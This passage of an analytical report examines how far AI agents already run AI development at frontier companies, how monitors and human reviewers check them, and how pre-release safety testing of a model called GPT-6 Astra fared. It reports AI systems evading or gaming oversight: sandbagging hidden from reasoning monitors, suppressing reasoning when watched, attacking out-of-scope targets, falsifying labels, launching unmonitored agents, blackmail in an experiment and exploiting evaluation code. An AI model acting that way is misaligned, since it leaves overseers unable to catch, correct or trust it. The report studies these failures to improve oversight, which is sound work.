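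Trammell argues that under full automation, little except a global, highly progressive tax on capital could keep inequality from becoming extreme. But citizens who lived on the proceeds would depend on the state for their income. Davidson suggests that a government could instead use AI taxes to give everyone money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have incomes of their own that did not depend on a new government decision every year. They would still need the state to protect their property, but taking people's property is probably harder than cutting a benefit.

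### Telling it apart from ordinary economic change

Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. A fall like this would be expected if AI were starting to replace workers, but profits can grow faster than pay for many other reasons, and pay can rise in dollars while it falls as a share. Even if AI caused the whole decline, the figure would not show that the government had become less responsive to workers, who still receive about half of all income. A stable share would not be very reassuring either, because Trammell's reasoning implies that the share could stay steady or even rise until machines can do the last tasks that need people.

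Figures on AI use have a similar problem. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that if AI writes all of a company's code, its programmers might have more power than before or less. It proposes planting errors to test whether overseers catch them, as a software firm could do with its code reviewer. A commenter adds that this would miss overseers who notice an error but keep quiet for fear of liability.

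In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to measure who has the power to decide. They call a group decisive if its members can settle an outcome by agreeing, and minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. They then track the distribution, size and membership of these groups.

In a town committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members can settle a question. There are ten such groups of three, all of them human. If AI systems take over two of the seats, only one of the ten consists entirely of people. Moon and Boudreaux call this AI enfranchisement. They use "human disenfranchisement" for cases where fewer people take part, as would happen if the town instead abolished two seats because software now did that work.

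The third pathway, agenda control, is harder to detect. An AI system could choose which two of forty proposals the five members saw. All five could still be people, and a count of votes would show no change. At the extreme, one minimal group decides everything. That group could be a single AI system or a human dictator, so who is in it matters as much as its size.

These measures suggest what to look for:

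| What to watch | Ordinary economic change | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who lose jobs to AI | Most find other paid work in time | Fewer and fewer kinds of work need people |
| Governments that come to rely on AI taxes | Respond to voters as much as before | Respond less than similar governments that rely on wages |
| People who oversee AI | Catch planted errors and overrule the system | Approve nearly everything, including the errors |
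| Returning decisions to people | Costly but possible | No longer possible, because the skills and staff are gone |

The comparison between governments would test the mechanism most directly, but it will take years because no government yet gets most of its revenue from AI-run firms. Organizations can test the last row now. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that they check whether they could still restore human decision-making. For example, a tax office could have its staff decide a sample of cases without AI for a month, while it still employs people who know how to do so.

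## How much of AI development AI systems already run

If control is passing to AI systems anywhere, it should show first at the frontier companies, whose staff get each new model before anyone else and use it to build the next one. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, uses the term "handoff" for the transfer of AI research work, review and decisions from a company's staff to AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) treats these three separately, which is useful because companies have handed over far more of the work than of the decisions.

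Handoff would be complete when AI agents built their own successors and no person directed, carried out, reviewed or approved any of the work. Full recursive self-improvement depends on what AI can do, while handoff also depends on what a company lets it do. A company could have a model capable of building its successor and still require a person to approve every step. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, the company had not reached full recursive self-improvement, which was not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

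### Doing the work

Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude wrote a few percent of the code the company merged into its codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, and Pistillo and colleagues put the share above 90% in November.

The share of code Claude writes does not measure how much of the thinking a person did. An engineer could specify every function and have Claude only write the code, or could describe a goal in one sentence and let Claude work out the rest. Anthropic tried to measure this difference by rating its research work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, and published the results in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

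The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes AL3 as the level where AI "collaborates," doing large portions of a task under close human direction, and AL4 as the level where it "leads," completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. In August, more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL3 or above. Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and none of the work was fully autonomous.

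The 26% suggests that Anthropic's staff now supervise a good deal of work loosely, after supervising almost none that way six months earlier. It does not support the claim in Pistillo and colleagues' summary that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions, such as safety assessments and deployment. Under the definition of "leads", a person still sets the task, corrects the agent's course and approves the result. Pistillo and colleagues also say later in the same report that people keep the consequential decisions.

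OpenAI instead compares its agents' running time with its research staff's working time. Until June 2026, the agents' total was lower. By mid-August, according to OpenAI, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Infobae reports that in October they ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Calendar days include weekends, so if researchers work five days in seven, this comes to about eight agent workdays for every human workday, rather than the 5.7 that Pistillo and colleagues give.

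An agent's workday is also not equivalent to a person's. More than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers had at least 16 agents running at once by mid-October, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some of those agents were probably doing work that no manager would have paid 16 people to do. Agents succeeded on their own at 79% of requests to monitor a training run and 72% of technical questions, but at only 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people also stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

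AI agents do best when someone has already set the goal and decided how to score the results. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these figures depend heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, so they do not mean that real training runs got 52 times faster.

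Anthropic's agents have also worked on a more open-ended problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

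### Reviewing the work

Companies review agents' work to check whether it is good and whether the agent did anything harmful along the way. Most of the published figures are about the checks for harm.

In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An AI monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. A second AI system reads the transcripts afterward and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases reach a person each week.

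Anthropic did not publish the total number of transcripts, but one can work it out from the share that the second system flags. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts that share at one to two in every thousand.

- If it flags two per thousand, 100,000 flags imply 50 million transcripts a week. People then review 50 out of 50 million, or one in a million (0.0001%).
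- If it flags one per thousand, 100,000 flags imply 100 million transcripts. People then review one in two million (0.00005%).

People also see only about one in 2,000 of the transcripts the system flagged. Pistillo and colleagues infer that OpenAI escalated between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its coding agents' transcripts for review.

These numbers count only dedicated safety reviews, and engineers also look at what their agents produce as they work. The 50 cases are the ones the AI systems ranked as most worrying, so they should contain far more trouble than 50 transcripts picked at random. Still, human safety review depends almost completely on the AI monitors. If the monitors and the engineer who set the task both miss something, a safety reviewer has almost no chance of finding it.

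It is hard to tell how often that happens, because when a monitor blocks one decision in 47,000, the agents may be behaving well or the monitor may be missing most of the bad behavior. Recorded failures include OpenAI's agents launching other agents with monitoring switched off. Apollo has tested monitors at both companies by planting faults of varying severity in real agent transcripts. Nobody has published a similar test of the people who review what the monitors flag, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for these reviewers as future work.

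Human review also takes time, and agents keep working in the meantime. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company did not end the run for another two and a half hours. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if a larger incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewers would need 100 weeks to clear them at their current pace of 50 a week. They accept that staff would work faster in an emergency, though not necessarily fast enough.

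AI systems are also taking on quality review. A Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before engineers can merge them. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's chatbot website. Engineers had missed those bugs, so the tool is an improvement, but it would still have missed most of the bugs behind the incidents. Anthropic has also warned that teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

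### Why each remaining human step becomes the bottleneck

Anthropic says that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code. Amdahl's law predicts this, because the steps that AI does not speed up limit the speed of the whole process. Even if AI did 90% of the work instantly, the whole process would be at most 10 times faster, and at 99% it would be at most 100 times faster.

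Suppose a research project used to take 100 days, of which people spent 90 writing code and running experiments and 10 judging results and choosing what to try next. Agents now do the 90 days' work in one day, so the project takes 11 days. Making the agents twice as fast would save half a day, while handing them half of the judging and choosing would save almost five days. Five days was 5% of the project before automation and is about 45% of it now. People still judge and choose as fast as they did before, but the time they take, once hardly noticeable, is now the main delay.

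Companies face pressure to remove people from AI development, and the pressure grows as they automate more. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for someone to respond. Without the waiting, the sessions would finish in about a fifth of the time. Competition adds to the pressure. Anthropic has predicted that once models help to build their successors, a company that gets ahead early could keep its lead.

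The law does not make full handoff inevitable, though, because it accounts for how long work takes but not how good the work is. A researcher who needs a day to notice that an experiment is pointless may save a month of computing. The agents that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested lacked that kind of judgment, so removing people would only have sped up work of little value. Computing power is also a bottleneck, and removing people would not create more of it.

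A company could also speed up human review without removing it, for example by having AI summarize each case for the reviewer, as Anthropic already does for the transcripts it escalates. But the reviewer then relies on the AI to include any problems in the summary.

### What people still decide

Pistillo and colleagues find that companies have handed decision-making to AI systems less than any other part of AI development. OpenAI says people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Senior staff such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees make the largest decisions. They used this authority after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy.

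OpenAI's usage data fit this description, since high-level planning accounts for a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce. But planning takes few words, and an agent's one-line suggestion to drop a project could matter more than a thousand lines of code. The source of the ideas is more informative. One of OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited the coding agent with key insights behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Another said the main idea was human but worked well only after the agent suggested a change. The researchers who handle later training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

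In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes trying to measure research judgment directly. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models only what had happened up to then, and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and its best model in April 2026 won 64%.

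Because Anthropic chose moments when the person had gone wrong, these results do not mean that Claude has better judgment than its researchers. In a separate set of 127 moments when the person's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is still progress, since every model was tested on the same moments. It suggests that researchers who are stuck would increasingly benefit from asking Claude, but not that Claude should choose the project.

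One could object that people have kept the most important work, and that AI could not advance AI research without it. Anthropic answers that breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude is good at. That may well explain why research can speed up without better AI judgment. But somebody still has to choose what to scale up, so the objection still holds for control.

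Anthropic describes three possible futures: progress stalls, AI development becomes substantially automated while people still set directions and judge results, or AI systems build their own successors. The company thinks its evidence points to the second. Pistillo and colleagues expect more automation, and write that frontier companies foresee complete handoff in 2027 or 2028. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but one that works under human supervision, and it says it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. One OpenAI researcher claimed to have better judgment than the agents about which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

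### Busier laboratories and faster progress

Agents could do a great deal of work without making AI improve any faster. The best outside evidence that they do speed it up is METR's estimate, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, that index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

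METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. That weakens the skeptics' explanation that Anthropic is simply spending more, though experiments and running the agents also use computing power. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI but says that AI mostly assists people and cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR also found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further in the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times as it got more data.

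The estimate covers only tasks that a program or a language model can grade, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

Other measures much more than doubled. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason appears in a discussion under a post by Thomas Kwa. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and every result needs a fixed amount of both coding and other work, even instant coding could only double the number of results and the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that much of the new code is for things people wouldn't previously have thought worth the effort. Some of it is useful. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, which the engineer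 in charge thought would have taken a person four years. METR (2026) accordingly distinguishes in its surveys between how much faster people work and how much more valuable their work becomes.

Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Their estimate may be exaggerated, but it is compatible with progress going twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, if AI made about 55% of the process 12 times faster and the rest stayed the same speed, the whole process would go twice as fast.

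Nobody has a reliable way to convert gains in researchers' productivity into gains in overall progress. In the spring, Anthropic's researchers estimated that Mythos Preview had made them about four times as productive, and the company said that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned both claims and guessed that progress would double if staff actually worked about five times faster. METR (2026) criticized a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and its framing, and said it provided little evidence about the level of risk.

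OpenAI's figures show an even wider gap between activity and results. Its agents' running time rose elevenfold in five months, while its own version of Epoch AI's capability index had been rising by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only about 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch estimates for frontier models since late 2024. Agents that started work in the summer may not have affected a finished model yet, and METR (2026) notes that such measures of output always lag. Even so, the elevenfold rise is a poor guide to how much faster OpenAI's models are improving.

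Most of these figures also come from companies rating their own models. Anthropic uses Claude to judge whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded, and OpenAI uses an AI classifier to do the same for its agents. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in using AI to evaluate AI's work. METR, which saw data unavailable to outsiders, found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. A company about to sell shares, as Anthropic is, might exaggerate to look capable to investors, but it also wants to look safe to regulators, so it is hard to guess which way its figures will be wrong. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

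### What companies could disclose

AI already does most of the work, so measuring its share will soon not be very informative. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report mainly on review and decisions, following a standard that CAISSI, the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, would draw up. Outside assessors would check the reports.

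| Part of handoff | What companies would report |
|---|---|
| Review | The share of planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and people |
| Review | The time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a fix |
| Direction-setting | The automation level of each kind of task, and any line of research in which AI leads every task |
| Direction-setting | The computing power that agents can spend on experiments without approval |
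| Authorization | A list of decisions reserved for people |
| Authorization | The share of planted bad proposals that people reject |
| Authorization | Every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway |

Planting flaws is an established way to test reviewers. US airport security inserts fake images of weapons into screeners' X-ray feeds, and medical laboratories must process samples whose results inspectors already know. People may try harder when they suspect a test, so a good score would be weaker evidence than a bad one.

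Reporting by line of research would show how AI's share of the work is spread across projects, which an average does not. If AI leads 26% of a company's work, it may lead about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or every task in a quarter of the projects and few tasks elsewhere. In the second case, some research would already be running with very little human direction.

The easiest thing for a company to disclose would be the list of decisions it reserves for people. The list might include starting a large training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, weakening the monitoring of agents, and shutting agents down. Anthropic has said it is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions as AI takes on more of the research, but it has not said which ones. Publishing the list would let outsiders notice if the company later removed an item. The list alone would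 not show that people were really making the decisions, because executives could approve whatever the agents proposed.

AI would be directing research if agents chose the research questions and spent large amounts of computing power on them, and the people in charge no longer changed the outcome. A company could test for this by planting three bad projects, which would waste money or make future models harder to monitor, in a list of ten that agents propose for the next quarter. If the executives approve all ten, they are authorizing research without directing it. They still have control if they reject the three bad projects, even if AI wrote all the proposals and will do 99% of the work. The company could also change its priorities, for instance by moving a fifth of its experiments to safety, and check whether the agents choose projects to match.

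No frontier company has published a test like this on its major decisions. The closest evidence is a trial, cited by Pistillo and colleagues, in which Anthropic researchers secretly assigned each AI agent a research option to favor. The experts working with the agents chose the favored option 86% of the time. That result is less worrying if they would often have picked the same option anyway, but it gives companies a good reason to run the test on the executives who approve training runs.

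## Whether safety testing keeps up with new models

Executives who approve a release rely on what their staff and a few outside organizations have learned about the model by then. If the tests miss something, they approve a model they do not fully understand. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, is a good case because the company published the outside testers' doubts along with its own results.

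### How a company tests a model

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, describes roughly these steps, some of which overlapped:

1. Astra had to pass tests of its behavior before OpenAI's staff could use it widely as a coding agent, and a period of restricted use came first.
2. Staff measured its abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research, and compared them with danger thresholds called High and Critical. Astra reached Critical for hacking and High for biology and chemistry, but stayed below High for AI research.
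3. They tested whether Astra would get around restrictions or lie about its work. They also had it redo part of 54,218 coding tasks from employees' past sessions and compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
4. Staff and hired attackers tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help, in some tests with its safeguards on and in others with them off.
5. Outside organizations ran tests of their own.
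6. An internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards were good enough.

The outside testers supplied evidence for the last step but had no vote in it.

### Why a result covers only one setup

One of OpenAI's biology tests covers the hands-on knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63%, below the experts' 80%, but it refused many questions that it might have been able to answer. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%. That is a cautious estimate of what Astra could do if someone got past its refusals, and the 63% applies only while they hold.

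Test results also depend heavily on a model's access settings. When asked to write a program proving that a software flaw is exploitable, Astra completed 2.4% of requests with its ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a setting for vetted security defenders.

The software around a model can also change what the model can do. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A customer with better software may therefore have a more capable system than the testers examined.

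Outsiders also often test a slightly different model from the one released. Apollo Research, for example, tested a near-final version of Astra. This is hard to avoid because the final version exists only shortly before release, but someone then has to check whether the late changes made a difference.

### How much time outsiders get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, down from several months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Government testing before release was new and voluntary. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes the November 2024 test of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first that US and UK institutes ran jointly.

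The known figures for 2026 are not much better. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read its written reasoning, or chain of thought, for two of them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. It did not finish testing how well people could monitor Astra when it works as an agent.

Some outside reviews in 2026 lasted longer. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks examining OpenAI's monitoring system, and METR's review of AI research at Anthropic took 11 weeks. But these reviews studied how a company works, and no model's release depended on the results. The shortest review with a published length came just before a release.

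OpenAI is partly right about automation. Apollo ran a single task 30,000 times in its three days. But automation does less to speed up interpreting the results. AISI noticed that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation. When OpenAI published the system card, AISI was still running experiments to find out whether this suspicion affected Astra's behavior.

Outsiders may also be testing a model after the company has built a better one. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Anthropic probably finished at least one of them while METR was still doing its review. Even a thorough test of a public model provides little information about the more capable models already in use inside the company.

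### What outside testers found in Astra

Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models and checked whether it falsified the data labels. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo then ran the task 20,000 more times with prompts explaining the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and Astra produced no false labels. But in some follow-up conversations, it repeated false claims to a human or failed to correct them.

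AISI's results were more worrying. It built a new test from recent incidents, including one in its own testing that summer. In that incident, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, an agent invented several identities to persuade a real person to accept malicious code into an open-source project. In the new test, AISI gave Astra hard hacking problems in a simulated environment where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled it out more clearly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. In a separate test, AISI found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

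OpenAI ran a similar test and got a very different result. Its release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI had placed vulnerable services near the target, while AISI provided a whole simulated internet. OpenAI warned in the system card that a zero on its test was limited evidence about other tasks, and AISI's 12% result shows that the warning was justified.

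The forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that OpenAI's training suppressed particular kinds of misbehavior without fixing the underlying cause. This would explain the gap between the two tests. But Astra also did better on tests that OpenAI wrote after the model's training had ended. On one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a warning or an access barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. So some of the improvement carried over to new situations, though not enough to make Astra reliable in all of them.

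### When a model recognizes a test

At one high setting of reasoning effort, Astra wrote that it might be under evaluation in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. Given this level of awareness and the limited time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned. Apollo had reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, according to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

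A simple calculation shows when this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *q* of cases when it thinks the situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a share *a* of cases, testers will see misbehavior at a rate of

(1 − *a*) × *q*.

Astra falsified labels in 0.17% of runs. If it never did so when it suspected a test, and it suspected one in half the runs, the true rate would be about 0.34%, which is still low. If it suspected a test in 96% of runs, the true rate would be about 4%, or 25 times what the testers saw.

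Astra may not write down every suspicion that it is being tested. If it did, then by this reasoning Apollo's 50.6% would not be very alarming. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none. The true share of cases in which it recognizes a test could therefore be well above 50.6%, by an unknown amount.

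When OpenAI replayed employees' coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. OpenAI then tried to correct for test awareness by removing every case in which either model had shown signs of suspecting a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is decent evidence of improvement, but it also depends on the models writing down their suspicions.

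A more direct way to judge a test is to try it on a model known to misbehave. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish companies' production models from models that researchers had trained to misbehave, including one called Hacker-Opus. If good and bad models are equally likely to pass a test, passing it is not evidence that a model is good.

Tests can also make models look worse than they are. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in 2025 AISI criticized many tests of scheming (secret misbehavior) for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. In a well-known experiment, Claude Opus 4 threatened to blackmail a fictional employee, but the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the model's other options one by one. The researchers replied that extreme cases show what a model is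 capable of. Apollo's labeling task avoided part of this problem by including control runs.

### Why OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI's main reason was that Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in most of its tests. The company had also strengthened its safeguards against hacking, pausing training to do so, and added a system that monitors Astra's work for customers and can stop a conversation.

OpenAI admitted that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models. When it told models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that they were doing so on purpose, a monitor that read only their reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch Astra reliably if the model tried this without being told to. In its defense, the company said that it had mostly seen such evasion when it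 asked for it, and that monitors that also see a model's actions do much better when those actions are plainly harmful. OpenAI said it would not let monitoring get worse beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it did not specify the limit.

A podcast episode by 80,000 Hours said that the testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. This fairly summarizes Apollo's findings on alignment, but other testers did reach conclusions. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers can measure a model's abilities much more easily than they can determine how it will behave.

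OpenAI's argument also depends on the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a weak standard because Sol was one of the two models that misbehaved in AISI's testing that summer. A model that misbehaves half as often is not necessarily half as dangerous if it is much better at hacking.

### Tests that wear out

When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%, and OpenAI described the benchmark as saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between strong models. Many other tests are becoming saturated too. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* ran Astra on 37 benchmarks and found that it scored at least 98% on ten of them, whereas GPT-5.5 had saturated four.

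A low score on a hacking test is some evidence that a model cannot do much damage. Once the test is saturated, with models scoring near 100%, evaluators can still use it to confirm that models are dangerous, but not to measure how dangerous the next one is. OpenAI has retired two of its hacking tests for this reason and may retire two biology tests.

Companies can write new tests, but writing good ones is difficult. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can attack known software flaws. In one task, however, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a version with only flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. The company also introduced three new biology tests. It found it hard to decide what score should count as dangerous, so it relied on internal discussion and a survey of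 14 outside experts. These thresholds may be sensible, but they have no track record.

METR has had similar trouble with its time horizons. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 more than doubled, from 5.7 hours under the standard rules to 13 hours, if it counted runs in which the model had exploited the test's own code. In 2025, METR had used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning for cheating and deliberate underperformance, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). That method becomes less dependable as models get better at controlling what they write.

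More realistic tests can cause harm. In one AISI hacking test, a setup mistake had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert. In the incidents Transformer reviewed in August, testers took at least several days, and sometimes months, to notice what their models were doing.

### Evaluators inside the companies

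One proposed remedy for short, shallow testing is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a three-week pilot. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the two found a way for agents to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. Outsiders with access only to the finished model would have had little chance of finding this. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes. The public saw only a broad summary of the evaluators' 61-page report, and the evaluators could not say what OpenAI had removed.

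In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without approval, and Anthropic may ask for redactions only in set categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, and that Anthropic compares the arrangement to inspectors that regulators place permanently in large banks.

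Karpf, the critic of Amodei's essay on pacing, objects that such evaluators have a reason to go easy on a company if they depend on it for money, and may change nothing if they can only give advice. Anthropic's answer about pay is that its evaluators must be independent, which rules out owning its shares or taking its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. In any case, who pays may matter less than who can end the arrangement. Anthropic invited METR voluntarily. By contrast, a national bank cannot dismiss examiners from its main US supervisor because it dislikes their findings, even though the supervisor gets most of its money from fees on those banks.

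The objection about authority is harder to answer. Bank supervisors can order a bank to change what it does, but the announced terms do not let METR delay a release. METR can publish its findings, which could embarrass Anthropic or prompt officials to act.

The small number of reviewers is also a problem. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a frontier company and that large banks get whole teams of examiners. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both can be right, because six people will miss a great deal but a small team can still find serious problems. At OpenAI, two people found a serious gap in three weeks.

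METR's review of Anthropic shows that redaction can weaken even a long investigation. As thezvi points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's finding about bottlenecks, so readers couldn't see the evidence for one of the review's most important conclusions. The review also left out the year's hacking incidents, which METR was investigating separately. The October terms allow fewer redactions than that review did, although the exception for model architecture could still cover some of the same material.

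### What a good testing record would include

To judge whether testing keeps up, people would need the same facts about every release. Companies could publish the date outside testers got access, the exact version, tools and safeguards they tested, which planned tests the testers did not finish, and which questions they could not answer. The Astra system card already includes some of this, such as Apollo's three days and AISI's unfinished work. If the list of unfinished tests got longer with each new model, testing would be falling behind, even if every model passed all the completed tests.

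The record should also show whether the tests work. A company could give evaluators ten models, three of which it had secretly trained to misbehave, and ask them to identify those three. Evaluators who did no better than chance would have no basis for calling a real model safe. The company would have to repeat the exercise with each new generation of models, because a test that exposes today's bad models may miss later ones.

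Finally, some test results should change what companies do. If evaluators cannot reach a conclusion, a company that uses tests to control its models would at least sometimes give the evaluators another month or release the model with fewer permissions. If it always released the model as planned, the tests would inform the public but would not help anyone control the model.

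## Whether developers can slow down

When a company gives its evaluators another month, its rivals gain a month to catch up. How cautious a leading developer can be therefore depends partly on who is behind it and how close they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model of this problem to show how a race could end in a disaster that none of the racers wanted.

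### A model of the race

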